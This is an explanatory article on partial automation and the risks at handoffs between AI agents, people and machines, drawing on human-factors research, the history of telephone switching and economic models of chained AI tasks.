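# Partial automation and the hazards of handing work between machines and people

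## What has to cross when work changes hands

Partial automation is the use of machines for some steps of a task while people, or other machines, do the rest. Lending software may score an application before a loan officer decides on it, and pilots may take off and land by hand but leave most of the route to an autopilot. The person or machine that takes over depends on what the previous one passed on. Knowledge, warnings and responsibility can be lost in the handover even when the steps before and after it work properly.

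The example of a refund at an online shop introduces the terms. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for her $180 back. An **AI agent**, a system built on a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, reads the message, looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy and fills in a form with a recommendation. A clerk reads the form and decides. A payment system then sends the money and records the payment.

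The refund as a whole is a **workflow**, the ordered series of steps that turns a request into a finished result. A **step** is the smallest unit of work that the shop could give to a person or a machine, and the refund has eight. A **segment** is a run of neighbouring steps carried out by the same party. The refund has three segments, one each for the agent, the clerk and the payment system. The points between segments are **handoff points**, sometimes called seams, and the refund has two. Their number depends more on how the shop divides the steps than on how many it automates. If the shop gave only the order lookup back to the clerk, the work would pass from the agent to the clerk, back to the agent, to the clerk again and then to the payment system. The refund would then have four handoff points, even though fewer steps were automated.

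A **handoff** is the passing of unfinished work across such a point, along with knowledge about it and responsibility for it. For the **receiver**, the person or system that gets the work, it is a **takeover**. Definitions from different fields agree that a handoff transfers more than information. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) defines a handover as the transfer of responsibility for an ongoing task. In *Tool: Handoff*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches hospital staff to pass on authority and responsibility along with information. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes communication between AI agents, which shares information, from a handoff, which transfers "operational responsibility". By this distinction, copying the clerk in on an email is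 communication, while putting a form in her approval queue is a handoff.

### Four things a handoff has to carry

The receiver needs to know the current state of the work and which conditions are still unsettled. The receiver also needs the authority to act and enough time to understand what was handed over. Any of these can be lost when the refund changes hands, even if nothing malfunctions.

A handoff can lose part of the state of the work even when the form is filled in correctly. Suppose the customer mentioned, near the end of her message, that the shop had already promised her a replacement. The form has fields for the order number, the amount, the reason and the recommendation, but none for replacements. The agent fills in every field correctly, the clerk checks the entries against the policy and approves the refund, and the payment system pays it, so the customer gets both a new machine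 and her money back.

The state handed over should also include how certain the sender was, which forms often fail to record. The agent may have wavered between "damaged in transit" and "damaged by the customer" before entering the former. Shi and colleagues point out that a near-tie and a firm judgment can produce the same entry, so the receiver can't tell how sure the agent was. They use the term "confidence laundering" for the way a shaky decision looks sound because it arrives in a clean format. For hospital handoffs, AHRQ includes the degree of certainty, such as whether anyone has confirmed a diagnosis, among the things to hand over.

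Unsettled conditions are easier to lose than they look. The shop pays refunds only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item, and the scan is missing. This is a **binding condition**, something that must be settled before an action is allowed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe such a condition by four fields:

| Field | In the refund |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not pay yet |
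| Unresolved prerequisite | The return scan |
| Responsible authority | The warehouse |
| Admissible fallback | Tell the customer that the refund awaits the return |

Now suppose the agent puts "return scan to follow" in the remarks. The clerk's instructions are to check the reason and the amount, and the shop's software treats remarks as background, so she approves the payment and the money goes out. Anyone who opens the case can still see that the scan is missing, but that fact no longer holds up the payment. Sun and colleagues distinguish whether a fact remains available to the receiver from whether it still restricts what the receiver does.

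An approval can also lose its limit when work changes hands. The clerk may approve refunds of up to $200, and she approves this one at $180. An hour later the customer sends a receipt for $35 in return postage, and the agent, whose job includes keeping amounts up to date, raises the total to $215. The payment system checks that the case has an approval, finds one and pays, although no one entitled to approve $215 has done so. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a design that keeps the limit attached. It separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person who answers for it, from delegation, a temporary right to act. In its example, an owner named Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. An approval limited to $180 in this way would have stopped the larger payment, provided the payment system checked the limit.

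It must also be clear when authority and responsibility have moved. AHRQ's rule is that the sender remains accountable until the receiver has acknowledged and accepted the handoff. Lee, Phan and colleagues (2016), in *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*, note that even after a good exchange of information, no one can assume that the receiving clinician feels as responsible for the patient as the sender did. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, describe control rooms where responsibility visibly moves with the seat at the desk or the headset. One ambulance dispatcher told them that plugging in headphones too early was "almost insulting", because it signalled taking over. The refund queue has no such signal, so a case may have no one looking after it between the time the agent marks it as passed on and the time the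 clerk opens it.

The receiver also needs time. The agent delivers forty refund forms at ten to five and the payment system runs at five, so the clerk has fifteen seconds for each form. That is simply the time the two schedules happen to leave. Patterson and colleagues report that the spoken update at a change of staff typically takes one to five minutes in ambulance dispatching, five to ten in railway dispatching, about ten in space shuttle mission control and ten to fifteen in nuclear plants. A single refund needs far less time than a reactor, so these figures set no standard for the clerk, but they do show that organisations with much to lose set time aside for the receiver.

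### What the receiver has to understand

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave the most widely used account of what a person needs to know about a changing situation. She called it **situation awareness** and divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean for the goal at hand, and projecting what will happen next. For the clerk, perception is noticing that the return scan is missing. Comprehension is understanding that the shop may not pay without it. Projection is realizing that approving now would send the money in tonight's payment run, before the warehouse scans returns in the morning and anyone knows whether the machine came back.

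A handoff can succeed at the lowest level and fail at the other two. For example, Bishop and colleagues note that a written report that lists every observed fact without indicating which ones matter leaves the receiver to work out the meaning alone. They also observe that the facts are usually split between system records and people's accounts. System records are precise and timestamped, but cover only what someone set up the system to record. People's accounts include intentions and expectations, but suffer from omission and faulty memory. Either may be the only place where the promised replacement appears.

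Patterson and colleagues list seven problems that a poor handoff can cause, drawn from research in shuttle mission control. Four are gaps in the receiver's awareness: a wrong or incomplete picture of the system, ignorance of significant events, unreadiness for the effects of earlier events, and failure to anticipate later ones. The receiver may also lack knowledge that the task requires, drop or repeat work already under way, or change goals and plans without good reason. Patterson and colleagues also see a benefit in handoffs, because someone who comes to a problem fresh is more likely to notice that the previous person had settled on a wrong explanation. This benefit is a large part of the case for having a clerk in the refund workflow, but it depends on her being able to look for herself.

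### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In the examples so far, the clerk is competent but lacks something the handoff should have brought. Automation can also wear down that competence. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants and includes some examples from flight decks.

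Her argument starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, and they cannot automate everything. The operator keeps the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. The operator must generally watch the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over.

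People are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant also installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If the plant automated because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how the operator could judge even that.

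Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has to act on minimal information. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

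This has two consequences. The first generation of monitors are former manual operators, who rely on skills their successors will never have the chance to acquire. And the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training, because ordinary work provides so little practice. Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

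Bainbridge reasoned from existing studies and knowledge of plants, and only later did simulator experiments measure how much performance suffers when a person takes over. Her argument also applies more strongly to some work than to others. A chemical process keeps moving while the operator thinks, whereas the clerk can usually put a refund aside until tomorrow, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Her point about the loss of practice applies more directly to the clerk's work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply her argument to AI agents that take over routine work and leave people to handle complex cases and critical failures without the familiarity that routine work used to give them. They suggest that systems should occasionally assign people tasks the agents could have done, accepting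 some inefficiency to maintain people's skills.

The **out-of-the-loop problem** is the loss of awareness and skill in someone who watches automation instead of doing the work. In its slides, SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, attributes the loss of awareness to lapses in monitoring, changes in the feedback people get, and processing information passively rather than actively. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking for oneself. If the agent flags suspicious requests, the clerk may assume that somebody has cleared any request it doesn't flag. She could do this on her first day, with her skills intact, so training that addresses one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

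### Responsibility and control

Having control over a result means being able to change it, while being responsible for it means having to answer for it. The two often move together, but one can move without the other. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* adopts a definition that allows for this, in which a handover is a transfer of control over the patient or of responsibility for the patient.

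Responsibility without control is the more troubling combination. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term **moral crumple zone** for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over its behaviour. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or by design. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing human experts in chains of AI agents merely to absorb liability. They think asking those experts to confirm more decisions is not enough, because people who receive too many requests may start approving them without real scrutiny.

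Some separation of responsibility from control is ordinary and fair. The shop manager is responsible for thousands of refunds she never sees, but she can change the form, the time of the payment run and the number of cases per clerk, none of which the clerk can change. The clerk's approval gives her control over a refund only if she is warned to stop because the scan is missing, has time to read the warning, and is free to refuse. Otherwise, the record of her approval tells us little about who could have prevented the payment.

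## Telephone exchanges: why automating one step took most of a century

A workflow can stay partly automated for decades, and its handoff points move as machines take over more steps. The American telephone network was partly automated for most of the twentieth century, even in the single step of **call switching**, which means joining the caller's line to the line of the person called. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch for this in 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephony through a group of regional companies called the Bell System, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

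Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, divide the ninety years into two delays with different causes. For the first thirty years, AT&T had neither a good enough switch nor a business that could run on one. For the next sixty it had both, but the switch paid for itself only in places with enough subscribers.

### What operators did besides connecting calls

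*Machine Switching Telephone System for Large Metropolitan Areas*, by the Bell engineers Craft, Morehouse and Charlesworth (1923), describes how a manual exchange worked. When a subscriber lifted the receiver, a lamp lit, and an "A" operator plugged a cord into the line and asked for the number. If the number was on the same exchange, she plugged the other end into that line. If it was on another exchange, she spoke to a "B" operator there, who completed the connection. A call between two manual exchanges therefore already included a handoff, which the operators made by voice over a separate pair of wires.

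The "A" operator also monitored calls, timed them and wrote the billing tickets. Other operators looked up numbers, built long-distance connections and helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line. In the early decades, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), an operator knew her 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police or a doctor. She could do these things because she was already on the line to connect the call. Once a machine made the connection, nobody would be there to time the call or to hear that the caller needed help.

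### One task on which many others depended

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task **integral** if it interacts with all the other activities of a business, and they regard call switching as close to this extreme. A washing machine can replace washing by hand without changing the rest of the housework, but replacing the operator affected telephone numbers, directories, handsets, billing, emergency calls, buildings and prices. In their formal model, automating an integral task on its own can lose money even if the machine does the task more cheaply.

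Numbering was one of the hardest problems. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give four digits, but a dial could send only digits. All-digit numbers in New York would have needed seven digits, which Craft and colleagues thought too hard for subscribers to remember. The company would also have had to change every number in the area before opening the first automatic exchange. The solution was to print letters beside the digits on the dial and to capitalize the first three letters of each exchange's name in the directory. To reach ACAdemy 1234, a subscriber dialled A, C, A and then the four digits. Only the few exchanges whose names conflicted had to be renamed.

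Billing required its own machinery. The new exchanges used a **sender**, a set of relays and switches that stored the dialled number and steered the call to its destination. For coin telephones, engineers designed senders that checked for a coin before letting the conversation start and returned it if nobody answered. If the caller did not pay within a reasonable time, the sender connected an operator, who asked for the coin.

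Customers had to learn to do part of the operator's work. Price reports that Bell managers had long disliked automatic switching partly for this reason. Telephone companies taught dialling through newspapers, radio and demonstrations, and AT&T made an instructional film in 1927. The film warned against mistakes such as dialling before picking up the receiver, according to The Public Domain Review's *How to use the Dial Telephone*. Exchanges also needed maintenance staff, and the company's spending moved from wages to equipment. A regulator had to approve any resulting change in prices.

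Feigenbaum and Gross reject the simpler explanation that the operator's job bundled several tasks and the machine could do only one of them, because telephone companies gave the remaining tasks to other workers once dialling arrived. They have less evidence on how much of the first delay came from these connections between tasks. AT&T's early trials found that automatic equipment brought neither significant savings nor better service, and the machines took until the late 1910s to match operators on speed and accuracy. The machines' poor performance is enough to explain part of the thirty years. The numbering problem is better evidence for Feigenbaum and Gross's view, since even an excellent switch would have been of little use in New York until someone solved it.

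### Why AT&T converted large cities first

In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to adopt automatic switching in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. The regional companies made the decisions, so AT&T kept no complete list of conversions. To compile one, Feigenbaum, Gross and their assistants reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages from 1917 to 1940 and added an AT&T list of cities with more than 50,000 people. They found 688 cities that had converted at least one exchange by April 1940. They matched the conversions to census records for 1910 to 1940, which gave them a main sample of 2,992 cities.

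| City's rank by size in 1910 | Share with some automatic switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

The newspaper search may have missed some small towns, but missing newspapers are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The data also imply that about 53% of Americans lived in a city with at least one converted exchange in 1940, close to the 56% of Bell exchanges that AT&T's records show on dial at the end of 1939.

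Part of the reason is that a large exchange can spread the fixed cost of new equipment over more calls. Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on how quickly the number of possible connections grows as a network adds subscribers. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about 500,000 and 10,000 have about 50 million. Operators in big cities had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and route calls over more lines between exchanges. If the cost of manual service is proportional to the number of possible connections, a machine that lowers the cost per connection by a given amount saves about a hundred times as much in the larger network.

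Operators handled only the calls people actually made. Census figures for the whole industry show 12.7 employees per million calls in 1907 and 12.0 in 1917, while the number of calls nearly doubled. A national average could hide rising costs in the biggest cities, but these figures don't show that manual service was becoming more labour-intensive everywhere.

Small independent telephone companies had adopted automatic switching well before Bell, mostly in small towns and the countryside. Their situation differed from Bell's because rural switchboards were hard to staff around the clock and a small exchange could use a fairly simple machine. Craft and colleagues credit the sender with making automatic switching practicable in large cities, where calls had to be routed among many exchanges.

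Price gives more weight to wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs were no more likely to convert early, which suggests that local labour shortages did not determine which cities converted first. But because they compare cities with one another, they can't rule out that a nationwide rise in wages helped persuade AT&T to start converting.

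Conversion then spread to smaller places as they grew and the equipment improved. *Dial Offices for Small Communities* (Meyer, 1931) describes one improvement, a new type of dial exchange for isolated towns. Bell Laboratories Record (1929) reports a forecast that more than half of Bell's telephones would be on dial by 1934. The share was 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, after the Depression had slowed new conversions. Feigenbaum and Gross consider the Depression and the Second World War too short to explain why conversion lasted until 1978.

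They also measured how conversion affected the workforce. In cities of up to 100,000 people, they compared the change in telephone employment after conversion with the change over the same years in cities that had not converted, allowing for differences between states and between larger and smaller cities. They describe the fall in operators as nearly 50%, but their estimate of −0.443 in natural logarithms corresponds to about 36%. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell more than the number of older operators, which fits the view that the calls left to people were harder. After conversion, companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and fewer electricians.

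Craft and colleagues had promised in 1923 that no operator would lose her job because of the machines. The number of operators nationwide kept growing with demand. Price puts it at roughly 178,000 for 1920 and 342,000 by mid-century. That growth did little to help operators in towns that had just converted.

### Passing calls between automatic and manual exchanges

A small city usually converted to automatic switching in one night. After years of planning, technicians cut the wires out of the manual switchboard and connected them to the automatic equipment within minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday. A large city converted one exchange at a time. The New York area had 158 central office switchboards and 1.4 million telephones in 1923, and Craft and colleagues thought it impractical to replace everything at once. They planned to use automatic equipment first for growth and necessary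 replacements, so for years any subscriber might call someone whose exchange worked differently.

The engineers arranged matters so that callers did not need to know which kind of exchange they were calling. The number took a different route in each case:

| Call | How the number reached the called exchange |
|---|---|
| Manual to manual | The caller told the "A" operator, who told the "B" operator |
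| Automatic to manual | The caller dialled, and lamps showed the number to the "B" operator |
| Manual to automatic | The caller told the "A" operator, who told a "B" operator, who keyed it into the machine |
| Automatic to automatic | The caller dialled, and the machines did the rest |

Calls from manual to automatic exchanges had one more handoff than fully manual calls. The "B" operator at the automatic exchange had a keyboard instead of cords, and she used it to turn spoken numbers into signals for the machine. Engineers could remove this handoff by giving the "A" operators dials or keys that controlled the distant machine directly. *Telephone Service*, a US Bureau of Standards circular, explains that the choice depended on the amount of traffic and on how long the manual exchange was likely to remain in service. The equipment had to recover its cost before the manual exchange was retired.

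To pass calls from machines to operators, engineers built the **call indicator**, a panel of numbered lamps on the "B" operator's keyboard. A lamp lit when a call arrived, and the sender stored the number until she pressed a key to display it. The lamp then flashed until she plugged the call into a line, and lit again if she pulled the plug out too early. Unlike the clerk with her refund queue, the operator visibly accepted each call and had a reminder of it until she had dealt with it.

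The call indicator worked only over fairly short circuits and cost too much for small suburban exchanges. *The Call Announcer* (1931) describes a machine that spoke the number aloud instead, using strips of film like those in sound cinema. Relays stored the dialled number until the operator was free and pressed a button. The machine then played each digit in about a quarter of a second. If the sound in any circuit grew too faint, automatic monitoring switched in a spare machine and alerted the maintenance staff. The first announcer entered service on 3 January 1931, more than a decade after Bell's first dial telephones. It was needed because so many operators still had to receive calls from machines.

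Automatic exchanges kept operators for calls that the machines could not finish, such as those to discontinued numbers. When a call stalled, according to the Bureau of Standards, a lamp alerted an attendant, who could speak to the caller and hold the sender in its current state while looking for the fault. This preserved evidence of the fault for the attendant to examine.

Operators handled long-distance calls for longer. *Automatic Switching for Nationwide Telephone Service* (1952) describes how, in the 1920s and 1930s, operators in nearby towns began to complete these calls by dialling through local automatic equipment. The machines took over part of the operators' work well before customers could dial long-distance calls themselves.

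### Which causes were peculiar to telephones

Automation is also slower in other industries when a step depends on the steps around it. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the US Internal Revenue Service, which had to create a new system of taxpayer identification and move work from local branches to central offices when it began to process tax returns by computer in the 1960s. Other industries also have fixed costs that are worth paying only at scale, but savings that grow with the square of the number of customers are typical of networks. Many organisations can convert one site at a time. A chain of shops can try new tills in one branch with little effect on the others, whereas an automatic exchange had to work with every manual exchange its subscribers might call.

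AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which could have weakened its reasons to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation more likely encouraged automation, because regulators limited the company's return on capital and AT&T could use new equipment to justify higher prices. They add that the transition was also slow elsewhere. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991. This is good evidence that American regulation was not the main cause of the slow transition. It is weaker evidence about the role of monopoly, since state postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries.

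It is harder to tell whether competition would have brought automation sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it, citing research that found cement plants with more competitors were less likely to buy more efficient kilns. The example of the early independents suggests that it would have, but their small rural exchanges are a poor guide to what a competitor would have done in New York. AT&T was otherwise unusually well placed to automate because it made its own equipment and had ready access to capital. A company that must buy its machines from others and borrow to pay for them could face delays that AT&T avoided.

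## An economic model of where automation stops

AT&T had to decide when to automate a single step, but a company that uses AI can often choose between a person and a machine at every step of a workflow. The best choice at one step depends on who does the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for a company that wants to minimise its labour costs. The results help explain where handoff points appear and why a company may leave a step to AI even when a person would do it better.

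### Chains of steps with one check at the end

Demirer and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing a step. In a **manual** step, a person does the work without AI. In an **augmented** step, the AI does the work and a person reviews and approves the result. In an **automated** step, the AI does the work and passes its output to another AI step without human review. An **AI chain** is a series of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last one.

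Their example is a data scientist whose job has five steps:

| Step | How it is done |
|---|---|
| Define the business question | Manual |
| Find and fetch the data | Automated |
| Build the analysis | Automated |
| Draft the report | Augmented |
| Present the findings | Manual |

The middle three steps form a chain. The data scientist hands the question to the AI and gets back a draft report, so there are two handoff points. She reviews the draft, but she doesn't have to look at the data or the analysis behind it.

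The cost of a chain is the time she spends on it. Let *t* be the time she needs to write one request and check one result, and let *q* be the AI's chance of getting a particular step right. The chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, and she repeats the request until it does. If the chain runs from step ℓ to step *r*, the expected time is

*t*ᵣ / (*q*ₗ × … × *q*ᵣ)

The model divides by the success rate because something that succeeds with probability *q* takes 1/*q* attempts on average. For the data scientist, the expected time is the time to request and check a report, divided by the product of the AI's success rates at fetching data, building the analysis and drafting. Only the last step is checked, so adding a step to the front of the chain adds no checking time, but it makes each attempt more likely to fail.

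### When a person keeps the step

Suppose requesting and checking a report takes 10 minutes and the AI drafts a good one 90% of the time. The expected time to get a good one is 10/0.9, or 11.1 minutes. Building the analysis, the step before, takes a data scientist 5 minutes. The company can leave that step to the data scientist or add it to the AI's chain.

| Arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|
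| Analysis by hand, report by AI | 16.1 minutes |
| Both by AI, which gets the analysis right 90% of the time | 12.3 minutes |
| Both by AI, which gets the analysis right 60% of the time | 18.5 minutes |

When the AI gets the analysis right 90% of the time, the longer chain adds 1.2 minutes to the time the report takes, much less than the 5 minutes of manual work. At 60% it adds 7.4 minutes, so the person keeps the analysis and a handoff appears between the two steps. The two arrangements take the same time at about 69%.

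The company could also have someone check the analysis separately. If each check took 2 minutes and the AI succeeded 60% of the time, the analysis would take 3.3 minutes of human time, and the total would fall to 14.4 minutes. Adding a handoff point can therefore be worthwhile when the intermediate result is quick to check.

If checking the analysis took 6 minutes instead, using AI for that step would take 6.7 minutes of human time, even with a 90% success rate. Judged by itself, the step should go to a person, who needs only 5 minutes. Yet including it in the chain adds just 1.2 minutes, because nobody checks it separately. In this way, Demirer and colleagues write, chaining can overturn comparative advantage, the usual principle that each step goes to whoever does it relatively better. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, attributes the gain to "saving on human time cost" in an interview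 with Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*.

### When the checker misses errors

In Demirer and colleagues' formula, the person recognises every failed attempt, but real checkers miss some. The following calculations, which are not in their paper, extend the same example to a checker who accepts every good report and one in ten bad ones.

When the AI only drafts the report, 1,000 attempts produce 900 good reports and 100 bad ones. The checker accepts the 900 and misses 10 of the bad ones, so 10 of the 910 accepted reports are bad. The same reasoning gives the other figures:

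| What the AI does | Good reports per 1,000 attempts | Bad reports accepted | Bad share of accepted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Analysis (90%) and report | 810 | 19 | 2.3% |
| Analysis (60%) and report | 540 | 46 | 7.8% |

The cheapest boundary may not be the safest. With a 90% success rate at each step, the two-step chain saves about 65 hours of work per 1,000 accepted reports but lets through about 12 more bad ones. It is worthwhile only if the average damage from a bad report is less than the value of five and a half hours of work. This assumes that a person doing the analysis by hand makes no mistakes. If people made mistakes as often as the AI, keeping the step manual would be no safer.

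Missed errors also change which boundary is cheapest. When the checker accepts a bad report, nobody tries again, so a careless check makes the chain look faster. In this example, the company would hand over the analysis once the success rate reached 65%, rather than 69%.

Some errors may also be harder for the checker to spot. A report based on a faulty analysis can be clear and well organised, and the data scientist reads only the report. Suppose she misses half of the reports in which only the analysis is wrong, and still misses one in ten of the other faulty reports. With 90% success at each step, the share of accepted reports that are faulty rises from 2.3% to 6.4%.

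Checkers can also decide how carefully to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a defect that escapes. Checking for longer finds more defects, but each extra minute finds fewer. If the worker judges the defect rate correctly, then as the AI improves, the worker checks less and the share of work with an undetected defect stays the same. That share falls only after defects have become so rare that the worker stops checking. A company that replaced its AI with a more reliable one might therefore save time without getting fewer bad reports.

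### The order of the steps and the number of workers

The model also implies that two jobs with the same number of steps suited to AI can gain very different amounts from it. Demirer and colleagues compare jobs in which every step takes 5 units of time by hand and 1 unit to request and check. The AI always succeeds at half of the steps and only 10% of the time at the other half. If there are ten steps and the easy and hard ones alternate, the best arrangement takes 30 units and has nine handoff points. If the five easy steps come first, they form a single chain, and the best arrangement takes 26 units and has one handoff point. Similarly, a lecturer can give the AI a whole block of preparation, while a tutor's preparation is mixed with constant exchanges with the student.

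When several people share the work, Demirer and colleagues add a **hand-off cost**, the time a worker spends passing work to the next worker. The term covers only transfers between people; they count the transfer from AI to a person as checking time. A worker's cost is the skill the whole job requires multiplied by the time it takes, including any hand-off. Dividing the work among specialists keeps wages down, because nobody receives an expert's wage for simple work, but it creates more hand-offs.

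One example in the model has three tasks. Without hand-off costs, three specialists are cheapest, at a total of 9 units. When passing on the first task takes 3 units of time and passing on the second takes half a unit, three specialists cost 18.5. Giving the first two tasks to one more broadly skilled worker removes a hand-off and lowers the total to 18. Hand-offs in the model take time but never lose information, so it can't represent a case like the refund form that left out the promised replacement.

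Better AI can also reorganise the work abruptly. Demirer and colleagues write the success rate at a step as α^d, where α is the general quality of the AI, between 0 and 1, and *d* is the difficulty of the step. They take a workflow with a short step that needs an expert and a long, simple step that a less skilled worker does. Its cost changes with α as follows:

| Quality of the AI (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
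|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Two people, no AI | 18 |
| 0.25 to 0.77 | The expert works by hand; the other worker uses AI | Falls from 18 to about 12.5 |
| Above 0.77 | AI does both steps; the less skilled worker checks the result | Falls from about 12.5 towards 2 |

The paper uses this pattern to explain why companies may gain little from AI for years and then gain a lot once they can reorganise the work.

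At the point where the expert leaves, however, the chain succeeds in only about 16% of attempts. The arrangement is still cheapest because the remaining worker's time costs so little that six attempts are affordable. But that worker must reject every failure, including failures in the step that used to need an expert. If the worker missed one bad result in ten, about a third of the accepted work would be bad. This figure is also an extension of the example, not a result from the paper, but it shows how much the model's savings can depend on perfect checking.

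### Three tests on American occupations

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions with data on 872 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks. They used human ratings of which tasks an AI could help people finish in half the time. To find out where people actually used AI, they took data from Anthropic, which had matched millions of conversations with its AI model Claude to O\*NET tasks. They counted 2,347 tasks as done by AI.

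O\*NET doesn't give the order in which people do these tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a language model made by OpenAI, to put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable sequence. All three tests depend on these generated sequences.

The model predicts that AI tasks will cluster together. In the data, unbroken runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, and occupations averaged 2.10 such runs. The researchers shuffled the order of tasks within occupations and, separately, randomly reassigned the AI labels, each 1,000 times. The real runs were longer than expected from the shuffled data, though an average of 1.45 means that many consisted of a single task.

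The model also predicts that companies will use less AI where suitable tasks are scattered. Firefighting supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, 32% of which are rated suitable for AI. Among these three occupations, AI did a larger share of tasks where the suitable ones were more tightly clustered. To test this across all occupations, Demirer and colleagues built an index of fragmentation. It counts each run of suitable tasks as one unit and every other task as one unit, then divides the total by the number of tasks. An occupation with five tasks, two of them suitable and adjacent, scores 4/5.

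The result depended on which tasks counted as suitable. When these included tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software, a rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done by AI. Under the stricter definition, there was no statistically significant relationship. The broader comparison has a further weakness because it adjusts only for the number of tasks that don't need additional software. An occupation can therefore have a low score because it has more suitable tasks in total, even if they are no better clustered.

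The third prediction is that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring steps. This can be tested by comparing similar tasks across occupations, which O\*NET groups into "detailed work activities". In the simplest comparison, AI was 12 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. Among tasks in the same work activity, the difference was 4 to 5 points, and whether AI did tasks two places away made almost no difference.

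This test is the most persuasive because it compares similar work in different surroundings. The result could also arise because workers in some occupations use Claude more for everything. Demirer and colleagues could not adjust for the type of work and the family of occupations at once, because too little data would have remained. But if greater overall use explained the result, tasks two places away should also have mattered.

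The generated task orders are harder to defend. The researchers tried ten other prompts and got similar results, with an average rank correlation of 0.6 between the orders, or agreement on roughly four pairs of tasks in five. The shuffling tests show that the orders are not random, but not that they match what people do at work. A language model might place similar tasks, such as several kinds of writing, side by side, and people might use Claude for all of them because they are similar. AI tasks would then cluster even if nobody linked them in a chain.

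The data also do not record work passing from one step to the next. Two neighbouring tasks may come from separate conversations, with a person checking each result. When Demirer and colleagues looked only at tasks classed as automated in Anthropic's data, the neighbour effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. They do not claim that any of the relationships are causal. The tests support the idea that people use AI on neighbouring tasks, but provide little evidence that people skip the checks between those tasks.

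### O-ring automation and the worker's time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the term in 1993 for production in which one failed step can ruin the whole product. David Autor, another economist, argues in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) that making one step more reliable also raises the value of improving the rest.

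In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the quality of the output is the product of the qualities of the tasks, so ten tasks at 95% quality each yield only 60%. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and when a machine takes one over, the worker can spend longer on the others. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a worker divides an hour equally among three tasks and reaches a quality of 0.8 on each. Overall quality is the product of the three, or 0.51. A machine then takes over one task but reaches only 0.7. The worker now has 30 minutes for each remaining task instead of 20 and raises the quality of each to 0.9. Overall quality rises to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.57, even though the machine is worse than the worker at the task it took over.

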